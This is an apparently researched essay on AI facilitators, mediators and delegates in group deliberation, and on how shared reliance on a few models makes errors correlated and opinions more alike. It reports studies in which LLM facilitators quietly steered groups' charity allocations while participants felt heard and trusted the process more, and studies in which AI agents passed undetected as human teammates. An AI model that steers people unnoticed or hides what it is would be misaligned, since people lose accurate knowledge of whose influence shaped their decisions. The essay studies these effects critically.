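The AI agents in these experiments differed in when they posted. Yan and colleagues' agents considered posting about every 25 seconds and did so half the time, or about a dozen times in ten minutes, whatever the group was doing. Alsobay and colleagues' facilitator posted every 90 seconds. Córdova and colleagues' facilitator posted only when it had a reason to, and was the only one of the three that clearly improved group decisions. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that timing was responsible, but it makes sense for an AI to hold back an objection until the group has a favourite and nobody else is challenging it.

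Whether the AI should write to everyone or to one person depends on the purpose. Participants in Córdova and colleagues' study rated the shared facilitator higher on seven of eight questions, and some with private facilitators disliked not knowing what the AI had told the others. Groups with shared and private facilitators made the same number of right decisions, but each figure comes from only 46 groups, so this doesn't prove that the two work equally well. Private messages can spare a quiet member embarrassment, and Córdova and colleagues cite earlier research in which private nudges worked better than public ones.

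Having an AI pass on someone's dissent is riskier than having it encourage them to voice it. If an organisation offers a private channel for dissent, Lee and colleagues recommend letting the sender edit the AI's wording and choose when to post it.

A gentle tone probably does little to weaken an AI's challenge to a group. Lee and colleagues' AI acknowledged the group's view before questioning it, and its own counterarguments didn't measurably lower anyone's sense of safety. In Hruschka and Appel's one-to-one conversations, a polite chatbot changed opinions as much as a blunt one did and left people warmer towards their opponents. A group experiment that varied only the tone would test whether this holds when colleagues are watching.

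Whether to disclose the AI is a harder choice. Lee and colleagues labelled the AI's messages, and the seniors found them easy to dismiss. In Yan and colleagues' study, participants could barely tell the hidden AI agents from humans, taking 31% of the AI teammates for AI but also 28% of the human ones. Hiding the AI would make its objections harder to ignore, but it would mislead the group about what those objections mean. In the numerical example, the committee would raise its estimate to 75% because a colleague seemed to have doubts, when the objection actually came from a program that objects to everything.

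Lee and colleagues suggest a more honest way to get the AI's points considered, by labelling them and asking every member for a short reply before the vote. They haven't tested this approach, but it would also give a junior member who agrees with the AI a reason to say so.

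## When an AI helps a group agree, does the agreement reflect its members' views?

A committee that has heard its doubters may still have to publish one position on the congestion charge, and it could ask an AI to draft a statement that every member will accept. If they all accept it, they may have found a view they share, or they may have given way to the majority or drifted towards something the AI kept repeating. The statement alone doesn't show which happened.

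### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind built the best-known system for this purpose. It is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how they trained and tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never talked to one another, because everything went through the machine:

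1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, typically about 65 words long.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts. It learned to do this from earlier participants' rankings.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, and picks a winner. It repeats the process to produce several winners, which the members then rank themselves.
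5. Members privately criticise the top statement, the machine writes revised versions, and the members rank those too.

Most of the selection therefore happens before anyone votes. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the machine infers people's preferences at this stage instead of asking for them. A follow-up paper by Tessler, Evans and colleagues, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), acknowledges that the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. It suggests showing members their predicted rankings so that they can correct any errors.

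The system combines the rankings by the Schulze method, under which a statement wins if it beats every rival in head-to-head comparisons. A committee of five might have three drafts to choose from: keep the charge, scrap it, or keep it but exempt deliveries. Three members rank them keep, exempt, scrap, and two rank them scrap, exempt, keep. "Keep" beats each of the others by three votes to two and wins, although two members like it least. If one of the three liked "exempt" best, "exempt" would win instead. So the voting rule itself doesn't protect a minority. A compromise wins only if the drafting model writes one that some of the majority prefer to their own side's statement.

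### What the 2024 experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with people by forming 75 groups of six and making one member of each the mediator. The mediators had some training and earned a bonus when the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. This is a modest advantage over amateurs, and it applies only to first drafts because this experiment had no round of criticism. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but no better at including the minority's.

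In other groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64–68% of cases. In a further experiment with 245 people, revised statements ranked higher when the machine had received the criticisms than when it hadn't. The criticisms therefore improved the statements, and members didn't prefer the revisions only because they came later and members had put work into them.

Groups also became less divided. The larger side's lead over the smaller side grew by about 8 percentage points on average. In a group of five, a three-to-two split is a 20-point lead and a four-to-one split is a 60-point lead, so this increase is like one person switching to the larger side in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the proportion in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

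Members rated their positions privately, so their convergence was not just public conformity. Reading other people's opinions was not enough to produce it either, since 372 people who rated one another's opinions without any group statement moved no closer together. Human mediators may also be able to bring members closer together. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in discussions where the group preferred the human's statement.

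The effect on minorities is harder to judge. Tessler and colleagues used a program to place each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", then calculated how much weight the statement gave to each side. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority stood at +1 and the minority at −1, the statement would have moved from +0.42 to +0.28. The measure is rough, because an opinion's place on the line explained only 41% of the variation in how people rated their own positions.

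Yet members' own views moved more often towards the majority. The majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in 20–26%, a difference also noted by Sharoff (2026) in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*. The minority therefore gained influence over the text, but more often lost supporters than gained them. Perhaps a dissenter who sees her objection in the statement is more willing to accept the rest. She may have been reasonably persuaded, or she may have consented in return for a minor concession.

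Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Opinion shifted in the same direction across the groups on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Habermas's theory predicts such shifts if people reason well together, but a biased mediator would produce them too.

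The researchers therefore checked whether groups whose statements leaned further to one side also moved further that way. They found a weak tendency that could easily be due to chance, and concluded that bias in the model was not driving the shifts. But every group had the same mediator, so comparing groups would hardly reveal any slant that all its statements shared.

### Is agreement the right goal?

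Some philosophers and political theorists object to the goal of consensus itself. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe (2025) questions what sort of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether it is morally inclusive. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) summarises the argument that Habermas himself never said deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the idea of democracy built into the machine, since choosing what to optimise also means choosing what deliberation is for. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) describes the political theorist Chantal Mouffe's stronger view that conflicts of interest and value are the core of democracy, and that people should embrace them respectfully instead of trying to reduce them.

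A system that searches for the statement with the most support can gain support by leaving out whatever divides people. Everyone on the committee could endorse "we want a thriving centre and clean air", which doesn't say whether to keep the charge. In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues accept that the method might produce short, bland statements in large groups. They suggest splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further stages. This would be easier to check, but it could drop a view held by a scattered minority. If one person at every table holds a view and the table statements omit it, the view disappears at the first stage even though 100 people hold it.

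The machine's designers reply that a group statement can say the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another, and that members can endorse it as a fair account of where they stand. They connect this to *meta-consensus*, which is agreement about the terms of a disagreement. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* lists three kinds that the political theorists Simon Niemeyer and John Dryzek distinguish. People who vote differently on the congestion charge could still agree that shops' takings and air quality both matter (normative), that a particular study of takings is credible (epistemic), and that the real options are to keep the charge, scrap it or exempt deliveries (preference).

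This answers the philosophical objection well, but it describes a possible machine more accurately than the one used in the 2024 experiments. In those experiments, the second model was trained to predict how much each person would agree with a statement, and the endorsement question measured whether participants personally agreed with it. High endorsement therefore can't show that people had accepted the statement as a fair summary of their differences. A machine built for meta-consensus would need a different target, such as whether each side recognises its own position in the text.

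Private mediation also gives people little chance to build trust or empathy, because they never meet. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, makes the related argument that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. AI facilitation may also put some people off taking part. Sharoff describes a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If the sceptics stay away, agreement among the remaining members is weak evidence that the public would agree.

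### Nine charities and $7,200

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI facilitators in live conversations with real money at stake. The 879 participants worked in groups of three to divide a donation budget among charities. This task had no right answer, unlike the hiring task in which AI facilitators helped groups decide correctly.

Each group held three discussions, with a different set of three of the nine charities in each. Members privately divided the budget, chatted by text for five minutes and privately divided it again. The final splits determined how the researchers distributed $7,200, and groups that agreed more had more influence on the payout.

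In the first study, 68 groups tried three facilitators in random order: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, all with the same simple instructions to help the group agree. In the second, 225 groups had one discussion without a facilitator and two with Gemini. Gemini mainly summarised in one of these, while in the other it followed a list of principles, watching for problems such as people agreeing without giving reasons, and usually responded with questions.

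The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, although all the estimates were slightly positive. There was little room for improvement, since the median group already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after the first discussion. This was probably in part because the payout rule rewarded agreement. The table shows what did and didn't change in the second study.

| | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles |
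|---|---|---|---|
| Members' messages per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Members' words, all three together | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Facilitator's words | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality in number of messages (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Global Fund for Women's share, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |

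The last row is evidence of steering. The average share in a three-way split is 33 points, so a typical charity that lost 5.5 points would lose about a sixth of its money. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and with nine charities and two facilitators they had 18 chances to find a difference. But each of the two falls would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

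Based on the transcripts, the researchers suggest that facilitators steered groups by repeating members' proposals. When one member proposed an unusual split, the facilitator often restated it in a summary, which made it look like a serious option and gave the others a number to start from. This would explain why the shifts were larger for charities on which people's allocations varied more. It doesn't fully explain why one charity lost money on average, because repeating unusual proposals should raise its allocation in some groups and lower it in others, unless most of those proposals were unfavourable to it.

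### Why satisfaction and trust are weak evidence

Participants clearly preferred having a facilitator, and many mentioned inclusion as a reason. It came up in 90 of the comments in favour of the summarising version and 106 of those in favour of the principles version. One participant said that the facilitator "made sure everyone was heard". Yet messages were no more evenly spread among participants than before, and people did not report feeling more heard in the ratings they gave straight after each discussion. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

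A facilitator that thanks a quiet member and repeats her point gives her some recognition, which has some value even if she speaks no more than before and her point changes nothing. An equal number of messages is not the only sign of a fair discussion. But recognition is different from influence, and a member can't easily tell how much influence she had.

She is even less able to detect steering. The 5.5-point shift shows up only when many groups with and without a facilitator are compared. Each group had one conversation about its three charities and could not know how it would have gone without a facilitator. Parisi and colleagues also report that people trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitators steered it, though average satisfaction with the outcome was 4.5 out of 5 with or without a facilitator.

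People can even prefer a facilitator that talks too much. In the first study, participants liked Claude 4.5 Haiku least, and it also wrote least. GPT-5 mini wrote 579 words in an average five-minute discussion, while the three humans together wrote 100. A company that chose its facilitator by user ratings might get one that wrote most of the words. People who cared more about the outcome also tended to want a facilitator more, so its influence might be greatest when members have the most at stake.

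The same caution applies to the Habermas Machine. Its designers report that participants usually felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure. Those are good signs, but the people in Parisi and colleagues' groups were content too. The private ratings taken before and after discussion are much stronger evidence.

### AI groups agree more than people do

Some researchers use groups of AI agents to predict how people would deliberate. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) tested this on 100 real groups that had discussed another of Peter Wason's puzzles. Participants see four cards, such as E, K, 4 and 7, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. (The answer is E and 7.) Shao created one AI agent for each person, gave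 it that person's initial answer and let the agents discuss the puzzle.

Of the 45 human groups in which every member posted a message, 51.1% ended in full agreement. The matching AI groups reached full agreement 85.2% of the time with the model in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the data, because about a fifth of the people had never posted a message and the agents almost always did. The gap was larger across all 100 groups.

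More agreement did not mean more correct answers. Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" so that the model could not rely on its memory of the famous solution. In reasoning mode, 98.7% of groups still agreed, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

In chat mode, the share of groups that ended with identical answers rose from 31% when agents could not see one another's messages to 87% when they could. The share of groups that agreed on a wrong answer rose from 4.7% to 32%. In reasoning mode, agents mostly reached the same answer even without seeing the others' messages, so some apparent consensus among agents is one model solving the same puzzle several times.

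On questions of value, groups of AI agents may instead agree less than people do. In a small test based on 20 people discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, the agents changed their assigned opinions less than the people had changed theirs. Five groups are too few to settle this, but the result suggests that subtracting a fixed amount of agreement would not correct the results of AI groups.

### Sending an AI delegate

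An AI delegate would go further than a mediator by taking part in a person's place. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform for such delegates. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It can then join discussions without asking the user, write an opinion for them, propose group statements and rank those proposed by others. This saves time and could give people a say in far more decisions than they could attend to themselves.

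The opinions that agents wrote for their users were suspiciously similar. Within the same discussion, the average similarity between opinions was 0.745 out of a maximum of 1 when agents wrote from their notes alone, and 0.649 when they had first interviewed the user about the topic, though only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from notes began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's default position on a topic was replacing the information it had about the user.

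Users can correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through the platform's own agents revised one. The rest may have been satisfied, or may never have checked what was submitted. A correction also changes only what the agent does in future, so similar opinions it has already submitted stay as they were.

The platform's winning statements were also bland. Two AI judges rated them the most representative among the results of ten methods, but gave them an average of only about 1.9 out of 5 for how far a policymaker could act on them. The judges based their ratings on the agents' profiles and opinions, so a high rating for representativeness doesn't mean that any user had recognised the statement as their own.

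Low and colleagues cite a stricter standard from earlier research: a delegate should lead the group to the same outcome that its user's own participation would have produced. Shao's experiment comes close to testing this, and the agents failed. Only 34.6% of agents in chat mode and 17.1% in reasoning mode kept their person's initial answer throughout the discussion. People also change their minds, but the groups of agents ended up agreeing far more often than the groups of people. Telling the agents to stay in role helped somewhat, reducing the share of chat-mode groups that reached full agreement from 98.7% to 81.7%. These figures apply most directly to delegates that argue with one another, whereas Habermolt's agents only write and rank.

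Part of the point of deliberation is that people may change their views when they hear one another's reasons, and this would be lost even if AI delegates represented them perfectly. If two delegates settle the congestion charge between them, the pessimist and the optimist still disagree as much as before, and neither knows the other's reasons. For now, delegates seem better suited to collecting opinions for people to discuss than to reaching agreements on their behalf.

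### How to tell agreement from steering

As with groupthink, members' private answers before and after the discussion can help show whether they really agree. If a member signs the statement but her private view hasn't moved towards it, she may only be going along with the group. The answer after the discussion should not affect anybody's pay. Parisi and colleagues collected private splits but rewarded agreement, so members had a reason to copy the others even in private. Asking again a few weeks later would show whether any change lasted.

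The private answers given beforehand also help to interpret steering. Suppose members would privately give a charity 40% of the money on average. If groups without a facilitator end at 45% and groups with one end at 40%, the facilitator may have stopped a forceful member from swaying the others. If groups without a facilitator end at 40% and groups with one end at 35%, the facilitator has moved members away from where they started. The facilitator lowers the share by 5 points in both cases, but only the second looks like a distortion, and even then the members may have learned something that justified the change.

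A private change of mind can still result from a slanted summary, so researchers also need to vary the facilitator. A council could give the same question to 60 similar groups, 20 with one AI facilitator, 20 with a different AI and 20 with a trained person. If support for the charge rises by 10 points with one AI and falls by 5 with the other, the result depends partly on the choice of facilitator. If it rises by 10 points in all three sets, the members' own arguments are a more likely cause. The comparison needs the groups with a human facilitator because the two AIs could share a slant.

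Researchers should also report minority members' answers separately, because averages can hide them. If four members rate a draft 6 out of 7 and a dissenter rates it 2, the average is 5.2. If a revision moves the four to 7 and the dissenter to 1, the average rises to 5.8 even though the group disagrees more.

Zaghouani also proposes checking the text itself by removing one person's contribution, generating the statement again and seeing what changes. If nothing does, that person had no influence, even if the wording closely matches theirs. But a person can influence the wording without the statement including what mattered most to them, so he would also score how well it covers each cluster of opinion and let members challenge it. He has not yet tried any of this with real groups. In his invented example, 12 of 200 people discussing city transport want vehicles that take wheelchairs, and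 the draft promises only "inclusive design". The removal test confirms that their contributions influenced the draft, but it takes a low coverage score and a challenge from one of the twelve to reveal the missing demand. If everyone else approved, the draft would still have 94% support.

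## What happens when many people rely on the same few models?

Suppose 100 people estimate how much the congestion charge has changed shops' takings. One person might guess too low because they remember an empty car park, while another guesses too high because they remember a crowded café. If their errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the average of the 100 guesses is much closer to the truth than a typical guess. But if all 100 ask the same chatbot first and adopt its error, averaging won't remove that error.

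### How many independent opinions does a crowd hold?

The error correlation between two judges, ρ, is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if the errors always rise and fall together. When *n* judges have errors of the same typical size, and every pair has the same correlation, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. A hundred judges therefore count as about 9 if ρ is 0.1, and as about 2 if ρ is 0.5. Adding more people barely changes this, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 in the first case and 2 in the second.

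This is because each person's error has a part that everyone shares and a part of their own. When ρ is 0.5, the shared part accounts for half of the average squared error. Averaging shrinks the individual parts almost to nothing but leaves the shared part unchanged.

Real crowds don't meet the formula's assumptions exactly, because some people are better judges than others and friends share more errors than strangers. The formula also leaves out constant bias. If all 100 people guess 5 points too low on every question, ρ can be zero and the average will still be 5 points too low.

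For yes-or-no votes, the formula is only a rough guide to how often the majority is right. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated that if 20 advisers vote independently and each is right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. Yet about 61% of those votes have at least two advisers on each side, so some disagreement is normal even among excellent judges. If a panel's members hardly ever disagree, either the questions are very easy for them or they are making the same mistakes.

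### When is a shared adviser worth the loss?

A shared adviser can make a crowd more accurate if the adviser's errors are small enough. Suppose a typical person's estimate of the change in takings is off by 10 percentage points and the chatbot's is off by 3. The table shows the typical error of the crowd's average, assuming the chatbot's errors are unrelated to people's errors.

| Crowd | Nobody asks the chatbot | Everyone copies it | Everyone moves halfway to its answer |
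|---|---|---|---|
| 4 people, ρ = 0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 100 people, ρ = 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 people, ρ = 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 100 people, ρ = 0.5 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

In every row, each person who copies the chatbot cuts their error from 10 points to 3. But in the second row, the crowd's average becomes three times worse. The other crowds gain from copying, either because they are small or because their members already share errors. Copying improves a crowd's average if the chatbot's typical error is smaller than the average's typical error without the chatbot.

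Moving halfway toward a chatbot's answer is often better than ignoring it or adopting it fully, because it combines the chatbot's accuracy with what people know independently. The advantage shrinks if the chatbot tends to make the same mistakes as its users, and it probably does, because it learned from what people wrote.

The loss of independence matters only where a society combines people's judgements, as in elections, markets, committees and science. Someone who wants to fill in a tax form correctly should use the most accurate source available, even if many others use it too.

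### Do different models make different mistakes?

If people used many different chatbots whose errors were unrelated, those errors could cancel out, as people's own errors do. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' errors are related, using two large sets of multiple-choice answers, one from 71 models and the other from 349. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second. Picking among the wrong options at random would have given 33% and 13%.

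Those baselines are rather low, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest, so two models with nothing else in common could both choose it. But models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors than other models did, as one would expect. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. So more accurate models may be less useful for catching one another's mistakes, even though they make fewer.

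Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, and every firm had the same job description, so not all of the agreement between models was error. But an applicant whom one model misjudges is less likely to get a fairer assessment from another firm.

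*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for the effective number of judges to nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. On two similar tasks, the best single model beat the panel.

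When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Human judges' errors were less correlated than the models', with an effective number of independent judges between 4.0 and 5.8 across the three tasks.

However, Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the most common answer among 100 people, and many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous. The models also labelled too many pairs as contradictions. Some of the shared errors may therefore be shared interpretations of ambiguous language, which people would find less worrying than nine models getting the same fact wrong.

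### Three models and a forecasting site

Forecasts of real events can be checked against what happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 already resolved questions from Metaculus, a site where people forecast events such as elections and technical breakthroughs. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula above, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, while Spiro's estimate is about 1.3.

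This figure is weaker evidence of shared bias than it seems, because subtracting the same outcome from every forecast itself creates correlation. If two people forecast a series of fair coin tosses and both say 50% every time, both have an error of −0.5 when the coin lands heads and +0.5 when it lands tails. Their errors are perfectly correlated, even though 50% was the right forecast each time.

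Forecasts don't have to be similar for their errors to be strongly correlated. Suppose half the events happen and two forecasters pick probabilities independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcomes contribute a variance of 0.25 to both sets of errors, and each forecaster's choices add only 0.04. The correlation between their errors is then 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, which is higher than what Spiro found.

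The 0.77 correlation means that averaging the three forecasts would bring little benefit, but it doesn't show how much of the common error came from misjudgement and how much from events nobody could have foreseen. Spiro compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those come from earlier research, and a fair comparison would use individual people's forecasts on the same questions. The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

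He then looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus community's forecast just before that month with its forecast the following February or soon after. The community had moved towards the models' forecasts, but also towards what eventually happened. Once he allowed for the outcome, the remaining movement towards the models was small and could easily have been chance. If the models' forecast was 30 points above the community's, the community moved up about 0.7 points more than the outcome alone would predict, with a plausible range of −0.8 to 2.2 points.

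The test could easily have missed a real effect, because it had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated. Spiro calculates that he would need about 500 questions to detect one reliably. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best model, so they had little reason to copy a chatbot. The site also reports the median forecast, which would hardly change if a few forecasters did copy one.

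Timing is an even bigger problem. In early 2023, ChatGPT had been available for only a few months, and OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4o, so nobody could have consulted it. The models in the study are also old by today's standards. We can therefore learn very little from the result about whether people are picking up errors from the much more accurate models they use now.

Spiro also compared errors by subject. Before ChatGPT, the Metaculus community was too optimistic about technology by almost the same amount as the models were later (0.250 against 0.249), and the pattern was similar across the other subjects. This suggests the models learned some of their biases from people, though Spiro compared only five subjects. If so, a forecaster who checks her hunch with a model may only get back the opinions that led her to it.

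### Are people's words and ideas becoming more alike?

Shared errors matter on questions with right answers, but on other questions the concern is a loss of variety. A society that debates the congestion charge needs people who think of the café owner, the bus passenger and the child with asthma, even if no single view is correct.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review research on variety in language, points of view and ways of reasoning. They argue that models favour common patterns because they learn by predicting the likeliest next word, and that later training on human ratings narrows their style further. Some of the studies they review compared people working with and without AI:

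- Indians who used AI to write about subjects such as food produced essays more like Americans', with fewer references to local customs.
- People who used ChatGPT to brainstorm had more ideas, in more detail, but the ideas differed less from one user to the next.
- Writing on Reddit and in scientific papers has become less varied in style since chatbots became common.

The first two results are from experiments and give fairly good evidence that AI can make what people produce more alike. The last is weaker evidence because other things changed over the same years. None of the three shows that people's beliefs have become more similar. Two neighbours may use the same phrases to argue for opposite policies, and someone who accepts an AI's paragraph about a festival still knows how her own family celebrates it. Sourati and colleagues say that no research has yet followed people's thinking over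 long periods of AI use.

The brainstorming result shows how individuals can gain while the group loses. Suppose four committee members working alone would each think of three ideas, all different, for a total of 12. With a chatbot, each thinks of five, but four of these are the same for everybody, so the committee has only eight.

### Does a chatbot offer less variety than a web search?

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how many different claims people can get from chatbots. For the paper's updated version, they asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to historical figures, with 200 differently worded requests per topic. They split the answers into about 70 million claims and used software to group those with the same meaning.

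Their measure, borrowed from ecology, is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where *pᵢ* is the share of all claims that make point *i*. It gives an effective number of equally common points. If four points each account for a quarter of the claims, the score is 4. If one accounts for 70% and the others 10% each, the score falls to about 2.6 because most claims repeat the same point.

Answers have become more varied over the past few years in most of the model families that Wright and colleagues tested. But every model still scored lower for variety than an ordinary web search. GPT-5 scored highest among the models, averaging 2,621, while the top 40 Google results averaged 3,110, about 19% more. The researchers consider this gap a minimum because they searched only for the name of each topic and their sampling method favoured the models.

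Letting a model consult web pages before answering raised its score by about 70% on average. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more of the standard account of a subject. Models also differed in whose knowledge they reflected. For five of eight countries, English-language answers about the country's history and public figures covered significantly more of English Wikipedia's content than of the local-language Wikipedia's.

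The gap between chatbots and search could be larger or smaller in daily life, because few people read 40 web pages or ask a chatbot about the same thing in 200 ways. The measure also counts false claims as variety, so a model could score higher by inventing things. It covers only what models write, not what users come to think. A chatbot that agrees with each user may preserve their differences of opinion while giving them all the same small set of facts, whereas one that gives everyone the same centrist answer may also make their opinions more similar.

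### How confidence can grow without new evidence

Developers keep training new models on what people write and which answers they prefer, and both increasingly reflect earlier models. A guess that starts with a few users can therefore come back to them looking like an independent expert's opinion.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop will eventually fix a population in false beliefs that new evidence can hardly shift. In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people all try to estimate the same number. In each round, everyone makes a new, imperfect measurement. The AI also adds up what people believe, giving each person's confidence the weight λ₁, and the people add in what the AI believes with the weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means fully trusting the other's stated confidence, and 0 means ignoring it. People don't account for the AI's belief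 already containing their own, so they count their own evidence again.

The group locks in if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.2. A unit of confidence that every person holds becomes 100 × 0.2 = 20 units in the AI, and each person then takes back 0.2 × 20 = 4 units. The same evidence now seems four times as strong. After ten rounds, it counts about a million times as much as a new measurement, so if the first measurements were too high, later ones can't correct them. With weights of 0.05, only a quarter of a unit comes back each round, so the effect of repetition fades and the group eventually finds the right answer.

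Whether the condition is met depends heavily on how the AI combines opinions. It looks easy to meet with 100 people, since any weights above 0.1 are enough. But if the AI treated the 100 people as one average person, λ₁ would be 0.01, and the group would lock in only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people do give less weight to each member of a larger group. They also mention forces that counter lock-in, such as fact-checking and abilities that models acquire without copying people.

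The theorem is also less alarming than the word "false" suggests. It proves that the group will almost certainly not settle on exactly the right number, but not how far off it will be. If the first measurements were good, the group could be only slightly wrong, though far too confident. The practical harm would come later, when circumstances changed and nobody could be persuaded to reconsider the number.

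### Looking for lock-in

Qiu and colleagues tested such a loop on opinions in ordinary language by simulating 100 people with GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. The simulated people held views from a Reddit debating forum on four subjects, such as whether population decline is good for the young. They consulted a supposed expert, another copy of the same model, which was given only the group's beliefs. After repeated rounds, the group had converged near one end of a 0-to-1 scale on every subject. On one subject, the average moved from near the middle to about 0.9.

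This is group polarisation followed by homogenisation, without any new facts. But the simulated people were all copies of one model, with instructions about how far to trust the expert, and they couldn't check anything for themselves. The convergence could reflect that model's own biases or its tendency to follow instructions.

The researchers then analysed real ChatGPT conversations in WildChat. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and measured the variety of those about morality, politics and religion. Over about a year, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after all three of the model updates they could examine, as one would expect if each update fed users' own ideas back to them. When they followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for differences between individuals, the estimates pointed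 to a loss of variety on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues describe this as early evidence. An update can change what people use a chatbot for, and GPT-4 data were missing for four months of the year. Variety in the concepts people mention is also a poor guide to what they believe. For example, users could all ask about abortion but hold very different opinions of it. To show lock-in, researchers would have to find people growing surer of the same belief and less responsive to evidence against it.

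### What people learn from a biased machine

There is better evidence that one part of the loop occurs in people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time.

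The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it answered "sad" 65% of the time. Then 50 new people did the task. For each group of faces, they gave their own answer, saw the program's and could change their mind. They learned the program's bias and applied it even in their first answers, before seeing the program's answer to that group of faces. They had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the program. While working with it, they gave "sad" as their first answer 56.3% of the time, and 61.4% of the time in the last set of trials.

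The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If a program can't predict a person's answers from the faces, it will be right most often by always giving the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the program on random answers, 53% of which were "sad". It then answered "sad" every time. When they trained it on correct answers, 53% of which were also "sad", the bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

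The bias did not grow when people learned from other people. The second group in that chain answered "sad" 54.8% of the time, about the same as the first. Participants were also less affected by the program when the researchers told them it was a person. But an accurate program improved their judgement.

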